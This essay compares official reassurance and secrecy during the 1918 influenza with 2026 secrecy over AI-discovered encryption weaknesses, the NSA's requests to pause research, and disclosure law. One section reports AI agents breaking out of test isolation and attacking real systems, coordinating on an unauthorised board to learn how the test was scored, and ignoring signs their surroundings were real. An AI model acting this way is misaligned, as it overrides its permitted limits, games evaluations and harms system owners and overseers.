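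Carol Byerly, a historian of the US Army, puts more blame on the Army's doctors. According to History News Network's *The Swine Flu and Historic Memory*, she argues that the Medical Department deliberately created a "national amnesia" by presenting the epidemic as an exception to the steady progress of medicine. Army doctors had good reason to want this, but they could hardly have influenced historians in Britain or France.

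A third view is that propaganda contributed to the forgetting. *Epidemics and Trust*, by Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, draws on Honigsbaum's work on British stoicism to suggest that the epidemic left a weaker public memory because people had learned to hide their feelings during the war.

The war and its propaganda were probably not the main reason the epidemic was forgotten, since neutral countries seem to have been slow to remember it too. The national histories that Phillips lists for Sweden and Spain date from 1990 and 1993. Later influenza pandemics also received little attention. Only three of the 124 sources in Balinska and Rizzo's review of research on how people behave in epidemics dealt with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Those were much milder, so the comparison is rough, but historians evidently neglected influenza even without the distraction of a world war.

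Families still remembered the epidemic. Richard Collier gathered the memories of more than 1,700 survivors from around the world for a popular book published in 1974.

### How new epidemics revived the old one

Interest returned whenever another epidemic frightened people, though not always immediately. The English writer Charles Graves had a history of the 1918 pandemic ready for its fortieth anniversary in 1958, but it was not published until 1969. The "Asian flu" of 1957 had just alarmed the country, and Graves recalled that no publisher "in his senses" would have risked being accused of frightening people further. No law prevented publication, so this was self-censorship in peacetime. In the Netherlands, an influenza vaccine manufacturer paid a journalist to write a popular history and had it distributed to doctors in 1968.

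Alfred Crosby's *Epidemic and Peace, 1918*, published in 1976, made the subject respectable among historians. Students submitted five university theses on the epidemic in the 25 years before 1976 and nearly 30 in the next 25. Crosby argued that historians should study biology as well as politics and religion. He thought the epidemic had affected private lives far more than public policy, with the peace negotiations as one exception. Cambridge University Press bought the rights and reissued the book as *America's Forgotten Pandemic* in 1989, during the AIDS epidemic, then published another edition in 2003, the year of the SARS outbreak.

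Barry's book followed the next year. According to Phillips in *The Recent Wave of ‘Spanish’ Flu Historiography*, Barry had planned it before bird influenza first killed people in Hong Kong in 1997, as a study of how American society met an immense challenge. By the time it appeared, governments feared that the bird virus would cause the next pandemic. Barry began advising federal officials on their pandemic plans the year it was published, according to the University of Rochester's *Historian John Barry compares COVID-19 to 1918 flu pandemic*. He later said that every federal, state and local pandemic plan he knew of included telling the truth.

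### Barry's argument, step by step

Barry (2019), in *The Past Is Never Dead. It’s Not Even Past*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, argues roughly as follows:

1. Officials played down the disease to protect morale.
2. People watched neighbours and relatives die and saw that the officials were wrong.
3. They stopped trusting anyone in authority.
4. With no reliable guidance, they became so afraid that communities began to break down.

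In The Wilson Quarterly's *Pandemics* (2021), he adds that reassurance did harm in two ways. At first people believed it and exposed themselves to infection. Later they believed nothing, and some of the sick starved because others were too frightened to bring them food.

#### Playing down the disease

Officials in the United States and elsewhere certainly reassured the public, but it is harder to show that they did so to protect morale. The National Endowment for the Humanities points out that health officers looked to the influenza of the 1890s for guidance, which misled them badly. In its printed advice, the government said that the proportion of deaths had generally been low. This advice reached most newspapers in the second and third weeks of October, when many towns were reporting more deaths than ever before. According to M’ikanatha's (2020) review of *The Pandemic Century*, Honigsbaum,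 the book's author, also partly blames false confidence in Pfeiffer's bacillus for the weak early response. Some of the reassurance was therefore sincere, but that would not have made it more convincing to readers who had just buried a relative.

#### Seeing the deaths

Officials could not hide the epidemic in a city where families kept bodies at home because they could not find an undertaker. Newspapers were also printing the death figures.

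#### Losing trust

Nobody ran opinion polls in 1918, so the evidence on trust is indirect. The rumour near Montpellier that officials had stopped registering deaths fits Barry's account well, but people's obedience is harder to reconcile with it. Scientific American (2021) describes widespread compliance with the American closures, along with grumbling and some open defiance that grew as the weeks passed. Barry himself wrote in 2021 that historians had overstated the opposition, since people surrounded by death accepted almost any measure that might help. People may obey an order out of fear without trusting the person who gives it, but anyone who argues that authority had lost all credit still has to explain why they obeyed.

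Voters did not turn sharply against their leaders either. Abad and Maurer, in *Do Pandemics Shape Elections?*, found that American counties with more influenza deaths gave less support to incumbents between 1918 and 1920, but the difference was too small to decide the results. In Germany, Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024) found a lasting shift towards left-wing parties in the areas with the most deaths. They found no evidence that voters were punishing incumbents, and think that people rewarded parties that seemed competent on health, apparently because they wanted the state to do more.

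Aassve and colleagues looked for traces of lost trust among the descendants of migrants to the United States. They used American surveys from 1978 to 2018 that asked whether most people can be trusted. Assuming 25 years to a generation, they estimated whether each person's ancestors had arrived before or after 1918. If parents pass some of their attitudes on to their children, families that left Europe after the pandemic should still carry some of its effects. For 18 countries of origin, the result was:

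change in inherited trust = −1.4 percentage points × influenza deaths per thousand people

By this estimate, a country that lost ten people in every thousand would show a fall seven points larger than one that lost five.

In neutral countries, trust fell by 2.2 points for each death per thousand, more than the average. On Barry's argument, it should have held up better there, because these countries had less wartime censorship. Aassve and colleagues suggest that freer reporting let people see how dangerous the disease was, so they avoided each other more. They also suggest that accurate information might limit lasting damage to trust, but they did not test this, and their finding for neutral countries gives it little support.

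The method is ingenious, but it relies on answers that migrants' descendants gave sixty to a hundred years after 1918. Some countries had only a few dozen respondents in one of the two periods. The question was also about trust in people in general, whereas Barry is mainly concerned with trust in officials.

#### Fear and disorder

Barry quotes the head of volunteers in one large city complaining that hundreds of women who had imagined themselves capable of great sacrifice held back while children starved. The Red Cross reported that people were dying of hunger because the healthy would not go near them. Balinska and Rizzo found reports of widespread panic in the United States and Australia. But influenza did not reach Australia until 1919, after the fighting had ended and Australians had had months of warning, so wartime reassurance is unlikely to explain the panic there.

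Much evidence points the other way. American newspapers carried hundreds of stories that autumn about schoolteachers and other women who volunteered to nurse or feed strangers, and historians know of no riots against people accused of spreading the disease. Barry also describes a Philadelphia doctor who drove twelve miles home one night without seeing another car. The city had closed its theatres and saloons, and the empty streets, though frightening, were partly what health officials wanted.

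#### Would the truth have worked?

Barry calls San Francisco an "almost perfect control" and argues that it held together because it took the disease seriously. The mayor, business leaders and labour leaders signed a full-page advertisement telling people to wear a mask to save their lives. Nobody starved, and when the schools closed, teachers volunteered as ambulance drivers and telephone operators.

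Barry's comparison is weaker than he suggests. He says in the same lecture that the masks did no good, so San Francisco's leaders gave people an urgent message that was also false. The city's experience may show that people respond well when leaders treat a danger as serious and give them something to do, rather than that they respond well to the truth. Barry also says the city had the fourth-highest number of excess deaths in the country.

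Another difficulty is that honest officials may find it easier to start a measure than to keep it going. He praises the Mexican government for its openness during the swine influenza of 2009, when it handed out free masks for public transport. Mask use reached 65 per cent three days after the announcement but had fallen to 27 per cent four days later. Balinska and Rizzo found that compliance also faded in 1918 as people's first fear wore off.

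### Comparisons with Covid-19

The pandemic that began in 2020 left evidence of what officials privately knew, which is usually missing for 1918. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl 2020) recounts that on 7 February President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, on tape, that the new virus was deadlier than even "your strenuous flus". In public he made it sound less dangerous, and he later defended this as presenting an optimistic face to the country. The United States was not fighting a major war at the time, and neither was China, where bureaucracy and fear of upsetting officials in Beijing blocked reports of the disease during the first weeks.

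Dahl warns against blaming one man, because many other governments and American states were also slow to act. He thinks there had been many general warnings over the years, but specific information about this virus came late and leaders were unwilling to listen to it.

In 2021 Barry drew the lessons that governments should tell the truth and that they should use public health measures, because they work. He had been much more doubtful about the measures in 2019, when he called the results from 1918 "not reassuring". His main example in 2021 was Australia, which had recorded 909 deaths when he wrote. That would be fewer than 12,000 deaths in a population the size of America's, but the United States had lost more than 500,000 people. Barry attributes the difference to leadership, though Australia could also close its borders far more easily, as it had done in 1918.

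*Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of research on Covid-19, reports that trust was associated with higher compliance and lower death rates. But it also cites a study in which people with more trust in their government considered the virus less dangerous. In some American counties, people who trusted their neighbours complied less, because the neighbours opposed the rules. Trust makes people more likely to follow whatever they are told, which helps explain why reassurance from a trusted official could be so harmful in the first weeks of an epidemic.

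Distrust also does harm. During the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, trust strongly influenced whether people would accept vaccination and treatment, according to *Understanding crisis dynamics during public health emergencies*.

### The case for keeping people calm

Officials in 1918 had reasons for caution that critics of government who follow Barry tend to overlook. Panic was a real possibility, and many doctors believed that fear made people ill.

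Morale also mattered because the war was killing nearly 6,000 soldiers a day, or about nine million in a little over four years. If a public gathering had shortened the war by just over two days, it would have saved about as many lives as Philadelphia lost in five weeks. An official who accepted some risk of infection for the sake of the war was not necessarily callous.

But the argument depends on reassurance helping to win the war, and there is little sign that it did. Philadelphia seems to have met its bond target although public meetings were banned for most of the drive. British newspapers printed a weekly toll of more than 4,000 deaths at the end of October without any obvious effect on the war effort. The Allies were winning by then. A frank announcement might have been riskier in April, when the German offensive was still advancing, but the disease was mild then and officials had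 much less to announce.

#### The swine flu programme of 1976

False alarms are a better argument for caution. In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, known in 1918 as Camp Dix. Laboratories identified a swine influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 virus. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that about 200 more had caught the virus. With 1918 in mind, federal health officials recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March.

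The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine from October, but in December the government stopped the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later put the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases in all. David Sencer, who had recommended the programme as head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job.

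An official who remembered Sencer would think carefully before raising the next alarm. But the affair is a poor argument for secrecy, because the harm came from vaccinating millions of people against a disease that was not spreading, and the news from Fort Dix did little harm by itself. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine, told the public what they knew and waited to see whether more cases appeared.

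Officials can lose trust by overstating a danger as well as by understating it, as governments found again after 2009. They had ordered millions of vaccine doses against a new swine influenza, but many arrived after infections had peaked, and the disease proved much milder than expected. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a study of Switzerland, describes the result as a "crisis of public trust", in which people doubted both the competence and the motives of health authorities.

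### How security can silence a warning

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes what happens when leaders treat a problem as a matter of national survival, a process it calls securitisation. A leader declares that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take emergency measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or limits on rights. If the audience does not accept it, the leader has only attempted securitisation. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to handle problems through ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

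By 1918 leaders had securitised the war, winning acceptance for emergency measures that included the press laws. Influenza then became bad news that might help the enemy. General March used this reasoning when he told Wilson that Germany would take heart if American troopships stopped sailing. A doctor who reported what would have been medical information in peacetime might now seem to be weakening his own side.

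Timing also discourages people from giving warnings. A warning can spoil a bond drive the same afternoon, and everybody knows who gave it, but the deaths it prevents would have occurred weeks later, among people nobody can identify.

An invented example shows how these pressures affect a decision. A health director must decide whether to warn people away from a wartime parade. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new disease is deadly, in which case a warning would prevent 1,000 deaths. A warning would also do some harm to the war effort, which he judges to be as bad as 50 deaths. If he cares only about the public good, he should speak when:

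chance that the disease is deadly × deaths prevented > harm from warning

Here 0.2 × 1,000 is 200, well above 50, so he should warn people. The answer changes if he comes to believe that a warning would do more harm:

| Harm he expects from a warning, counted in deaths | Chance of a deadly disease needed to justify it | His decision at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | Warn |
| 50 | 5 per cent | Warn |
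| 300 | 30 per cent | Stay silent |

The disease is the same in every row. An honest and humane official can convince himself to stay silent if the people around him exaggerate how much the news would help the enemy, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to correct them.

He also has a career reason to stay silent. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the mayor will dismiss him for giving a warning. If he says nothing, he loses his job only if the disease proves deadly, which has a 20 per cent chance, and people then blame him, which has a 25 per cent chance. His risk from silence is therefore 5 per cent, a twelfth of his risk from giving a warning. Even if he were certain that the disease was deadly, his risk from silence would be only 25 per cent.

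Real officials also care about duty and reputation, and some have to face voters. Walden and Zhukov (2021), in *Are Competitive Elections Good for Your Health?*, found that in 1918 American officials in danger of losing elections introduced more closure measures, kept them longer and enforced them more strictly. Evidently, politicians who feared voters did not always think doing nothing was safest. Philadelphia's Krusen, by contrast, answered to a mayor who could dismiss him at will.

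### When a security label helps

Calling a disease a security threat can also draw attention to it. In 2000 the US National Intelligence Council, which advises the government on long-term dangers, warned that new infectious diseases would endanger Americans and complicate the country's security. Political scientists began using the label "health security" the same year. According to Phillips, a Defense Department agency later paid historians at the University of Michigan to study communities that had largely escaped influenza in 1918. The historians found seven, which had isolated themselves early. They also produced the online encyclopedia of the epidemic in American cities. The project provided some of the best evidence on what officials had done wrong in wartime.

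Much larger sums followed. Barry said in 2019 that the United States had spent about $4 billion on influenza since bird influenza returned in 2003 and 2004. Before that, West Nile virus had received more federal research money than influenza, although West Nile killed only 283 Americans in its worst year and ordinary influenza killed thousands every year. The bird virus was alarming enough to attract money however officials described it, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from treating disease as a security problem.

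The effect of the label depends on what people see as the enemy. In 1918 the Public Health Service compared coughs and sneezes to poison gas, which made the disease the enemy and gave people a patriotic reason to talk about it. When the enemy is a rival country, an epidemic at home is a weakness that patriotic people have reason to keep quiet about.

Attention won in this way may not last, because a disease is only one of many threats that need attention. In testimony in January 2019, the US Director of National Intelligence warned of a future pandemic, but also of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. That September the government stopped funding PREDICT, a ten-year-old programme that searched for animal viruses capable of infecting people. Security agencies also tend to give their warnings in private. In February 2020, when Covid-19 was probably already spreading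 in the United States, intelligence officials gave two congressional committees a classified briefing on the growing danger.

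## Artificial intelligence and state rivalry, 2025 to December 2026

In 2026 American intelligence officials again learned of a danger in private, this time from artificial intelligence (AI) companies. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. On 2 December the government told the public that such weaknesses existed, but not what they were. The United States and China were competing to build the most powerful AI, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

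Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argues that such secrecy leaves the people at risk guessing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's right to decide who sees such research. Another view is that companies and governments pay more attention to warnings from a security agency, and some events of that week support it. Most precedents in this debate have come from the history of cryptography, the science of codes, rather than from 1918. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the government's latest plans with its failed attempt in the 1990s to control advanced encryption programs.

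### What the companies found

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key, even if others are listening. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so governments had spent years asking organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might break public-key encryption through mathematics alone.

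By then the companies were already discussing the possibility with the government. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials and companies kept these conversations secret for months.

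The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, then asked the companies to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the agency wanted only a small team, coordinating closely with it, to do any further work. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

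| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes AI-discovered attacks on two encryption methods |
| Summer onwards | Companies privately discuss their progress with the government |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly pause their cryptography research |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on lattice cryptography, a basis of the new post-quantum standards |
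| 2 December | American agencies announce weaknesses in encryption now in use |
| 3 December | A British agency confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

Many readers confused Anthropic's research of 30 November with the secret discoveries. The research described a theoretical attack on the replacement standards, and the attack would need a powerful quantum computer. The secret weaknesses were in older methods already in use.

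### What they withheld

In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

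| Information | Withheld from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which encryption methods are affected | The public and most cryptographers | British officials referred questions about this to the NSA |
| The companies' methods and the exact dates of discovery | People outside the small group with access | Apparently to avoid helping attackers |
| The request to pause research | The public, until journalists reported it | No official explanation, though officials feared Chinese theft |
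| Decisions to reject or pull back several unreleased models | The public | Unclear, according to VandeHei |

Some of this secrecy is normal. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker first and publish after a repair is ready or a deadline has passed. Anthropic's earlier conduct fits that custom. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company also showed its November research to outside cryptographers before publishing it. Anthropic seems to have held back only the attacks that might hurt someone now.

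The government's role in the decision was less normal. A software maker can often repair a flaw in weeks, but replacing a mathematical method across the internet takes years, and the companies gave no date for publishing the details. The NSA also had competing interests, because it protects American secrets but might use a weakness that endangers a bank to spy on a foreign government. There is no evidence that its interest in spying influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the details are secret.

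Historians can criticise Arthur Newsholme, the British medical officer, because they know roughly when influenza became dangerous and when he issued his memorandum. In the encryption case, the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and the government warned the public on 2 December. Because the date of discovery has been withheld, outsiders cannot calculate how long the public waited for that warning.

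### A warning without details

The first official messages seemed to contradict each other. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Kobie (2026) concluded in *Confused by warnings?* that the security agencies could not agree on whether AI threatened encryption.

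Both messages could be true, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it once they have a way to break it. A common rule, usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, is that an organisation is already late if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years and needs four years to change its systems. The last records it sends under the old encryption, in year 4, must stay secret until year 24. If a foreign agency breaks that encryption in year 10, it can read every record it has intercepted and stored. The hospital therefore needs to hurry, even though nobody can break its encryption today.

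Officials did not explain this clearly enough to prevent alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on older cryptography, fell sharply. Rumours had already spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. By 5 December officials and companies were working together to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

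Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded similarly. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but he declined to name the affected methods. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security", and he said people should not worry about their bank accounts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports his estimate that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The prime minister's office agreed that the risk was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

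These statements resemble the official reassurances of 1918, but the comparison holds only if the speakers knew or suspected that the danger was greater than they said. The British assessment is not fully independent, since the Americans supplied the information. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is somewhat reassuring, but the companies and governments were keeping that kind of evidence secret.

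The companies' own timetables are a reason for concern. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. An American executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The companies that made the discovery therefore set themselves earlier deadlines than either government set for most organisations, though this may only mean that software companies can change their systems faster than a hospital or a ministry can.

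#### Who was left to explain it

Soghoian's main complaint in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is that almost nobody who understood the problem could talk about it. As he understands it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. Anyone who spoke risked losing access to information about the most important event in their field. Academic cryptographers had said little, and the public had to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

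If Soghoian is right, this is close to the informal control that French editors experienced under Clemenceau, when an aide could advise them by telephone without a written order. An expert who wants to attend the next briefing has a strong reason to self-censor, even if nobody threatens to prosecute. Soghoian offers this as his understanding and names no one silenced in this way.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian encryption standards, might have been a more trusted source. But NIST (2026) named no methods and gave no technical details in the statement it posted late on 3 December, according to Soghoian. He found the NSA more informative, although many cryptographers distrust it.

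Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave a much plainer warning. He said that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected, which officials had not said. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several widely used methods, but it did not say that anyone had weakened them, and it allowed a larger version of RSA as a temporary measure.

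#### Did the security label help?

Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Eight large technology companies supported the warning on the same day, and Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. Earlier advice about quantum computers had been much less effective. Kobie cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies were on course to take the necessary precautions in time.

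This is good evidence that a security agency can get a warning heard, but weaker evidence that the problem had to be described as a contest between states. News of a real weakness would have alarmed engineers whoever announced it. The official statement on the NSA website opens with the claim that "The United States has long led the world" in advanced technology, which does not help an engineer decide what to replace.

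In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, had also warned that serious AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A public warning served the agencies' aim of getting companies to strengthen their defences.

### Can a pause keep the secret?

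In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Altman defended the government's role. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of a special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. VandeHei called the secret cooperation "smart, proactive thinking", partly because he thinks only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis.

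Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, accepts part of this argument. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to judge it and respond. But she distinguishes caution about publication from slowing research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If the research stops, methods with hidden weaknesses stay in use. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies.

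Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Her argument does not depend on that interest, and other specialists had made a similar argument. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that AI had become good at attacking encryption at an ideal time, because the world was just choosing new encryption methods (quoted in Willison 2026). Public attacks could show which of those methods deserved confidence.

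In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Yet according to Reuters' sources, both companies had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. If so, they may have disagreed with the request but complied anyway, or seen a short pause as different from a general slowdown.

Reuters gives figures that show what is at stake. One source said the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on cryptography at full speed, a 60-day pause would use up two-thirds of that lead:

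90 days − 60 days = 30 days

The calculation is rough because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability, not their skill at breaking codes. A particular discovery might also need unusual expertise or a lot of computing power. But the estimate suggests that a rival could repeat the discovery within months, while governments expect replacing old encryption to take years. Secrecy can give defenders a head start, but probably not enough time to finish replacing it. Soghoian sees the same weakness in the policy, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

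By early December the NSA was considering stricter rules, including government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at any important code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Such rules would be awkward for companies that employ foreign experts. One source said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

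### Bad news that the companies published

AI companies published detailed accounts of some very embarrassing failures from 2026, so rivalry with China did not silence every warning about AI.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. After investigating, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then admitted in its own report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

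Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This was a fairly frank conclusion, since the company could have blamed the faulty set-up alone.

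Foreign governments could learn from these reports that leading American companies had lost control of some of their systems. General March would have worried that this would encourage the enemy. The companies published the reports anyway, and the reports contain no sign that the government tried to stop them.

However, these incidents would have been hard to hide. The agents had broken into other people's systems, and those people could have spoken publicly, just as people in Brest and Lorient already knew about many of the deaths there in 1918. A company that hides such an incident also risks a worse scandal if the victim reveals it.

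Commercial motives make the companies' conduct harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and had to persuade investors that business was sound and governments that their models were safe. In September OpenAI announced that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The warning was real, but it also served to advertise the model's power to customers. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the two companies and more than 100 others had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories, such as Microsoft, also sell security services.

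#### The models nobody outside can see

The public knows much less about models that the companies have not released. On 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training such models.

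OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make the model safe. Neither the companies' responses nor the article gives outsiders enough information to judge how dangerous the models are. But employees' fears did reach the press while the companies were competing with each other and with China.

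VandeHei also reports that the government examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If officials blocked a model because it was dangerous, they may have protected people. But researchers elsewhere could not learn from the decision, and neither voters nor other governments could ask whether the companies should be building such models at all.

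### Who may report a danger

In 1918 federal employees could lose their jobs for "unpatriotic" language. Employees of AI companies have more protection, but the rules are patchy and weakest where national security is involved.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. This definition is narrow enough that a break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the law.

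The act also forbids companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and others would have to rely on more general laws. Companies may remove information from their published safety documents to protect national security if they give the reason and keep the full version for five years. The public cannot obtain the incident reports under California's open-records law.

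Federal protection is weaker. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees who report dangerous weaknesses or illegal conduct in AI, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. Existing law protects employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors when they take concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but it does not protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper. A 1950 law, codified beside the surviving parts of the 1917 Espionage Act, makes it a crime to publish classified information about American codes and ciphers. The NSA's proposed clearances could bring more AI researchers under such restrictions.

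The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice in 2025 under which they should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the whistleblower law leaves national rules on classified information in place. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research covers the tests in which agents escaped.

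Disclosing problems can also hurt companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. California had already sued OpenAI over the July attack. Regulators should investigate such incidents, but if they learn mainly about companies that report them, more secretive companies will look safer, much as the countries at war looked healthier than Spain in 1918.

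On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Three days later a British official declined to tell journalists which encryption methods were at risk. A promise to disclose risks would not necessarily have required him to answer, and signatories would probably want an exception for national security. The value of any agreement will depend heavily on how broad that exception is.

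### How far the comparison with 1918 holds

In 1918, hiding the number of sick civilians in Philadelphia did nothing to slow the influenza, and it made people less careful. Secrecy about a weakness in encryption, however, may protect the people it keeps uninformed, because an attacker who reads about the weakness can use it. This difference is a strong reason not to treat the encryption case as a repetition of 1918.

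The difference is smaller for military news, because an army's sickness rates were useful to its enemy. The censor of the 1917 medical paper cut the name of Etaples, which he thought would help Germany, but left the warning in.

Officials can attempt the same with AI, but some parts of a warning are easier to release than others:

| What officials could publish | How it helps defenders | How it could help attackers |
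|---|---|---|
| Older encryption is weaker than believed, and here is its replacement | They can start replacing it | It tells them that a search may succeed |
| The names of the affected methods | They know which systems to replace first | It narrows the search |
| A full description of the weakness | Independent experts can check how serious it is | It could save them most of the work |

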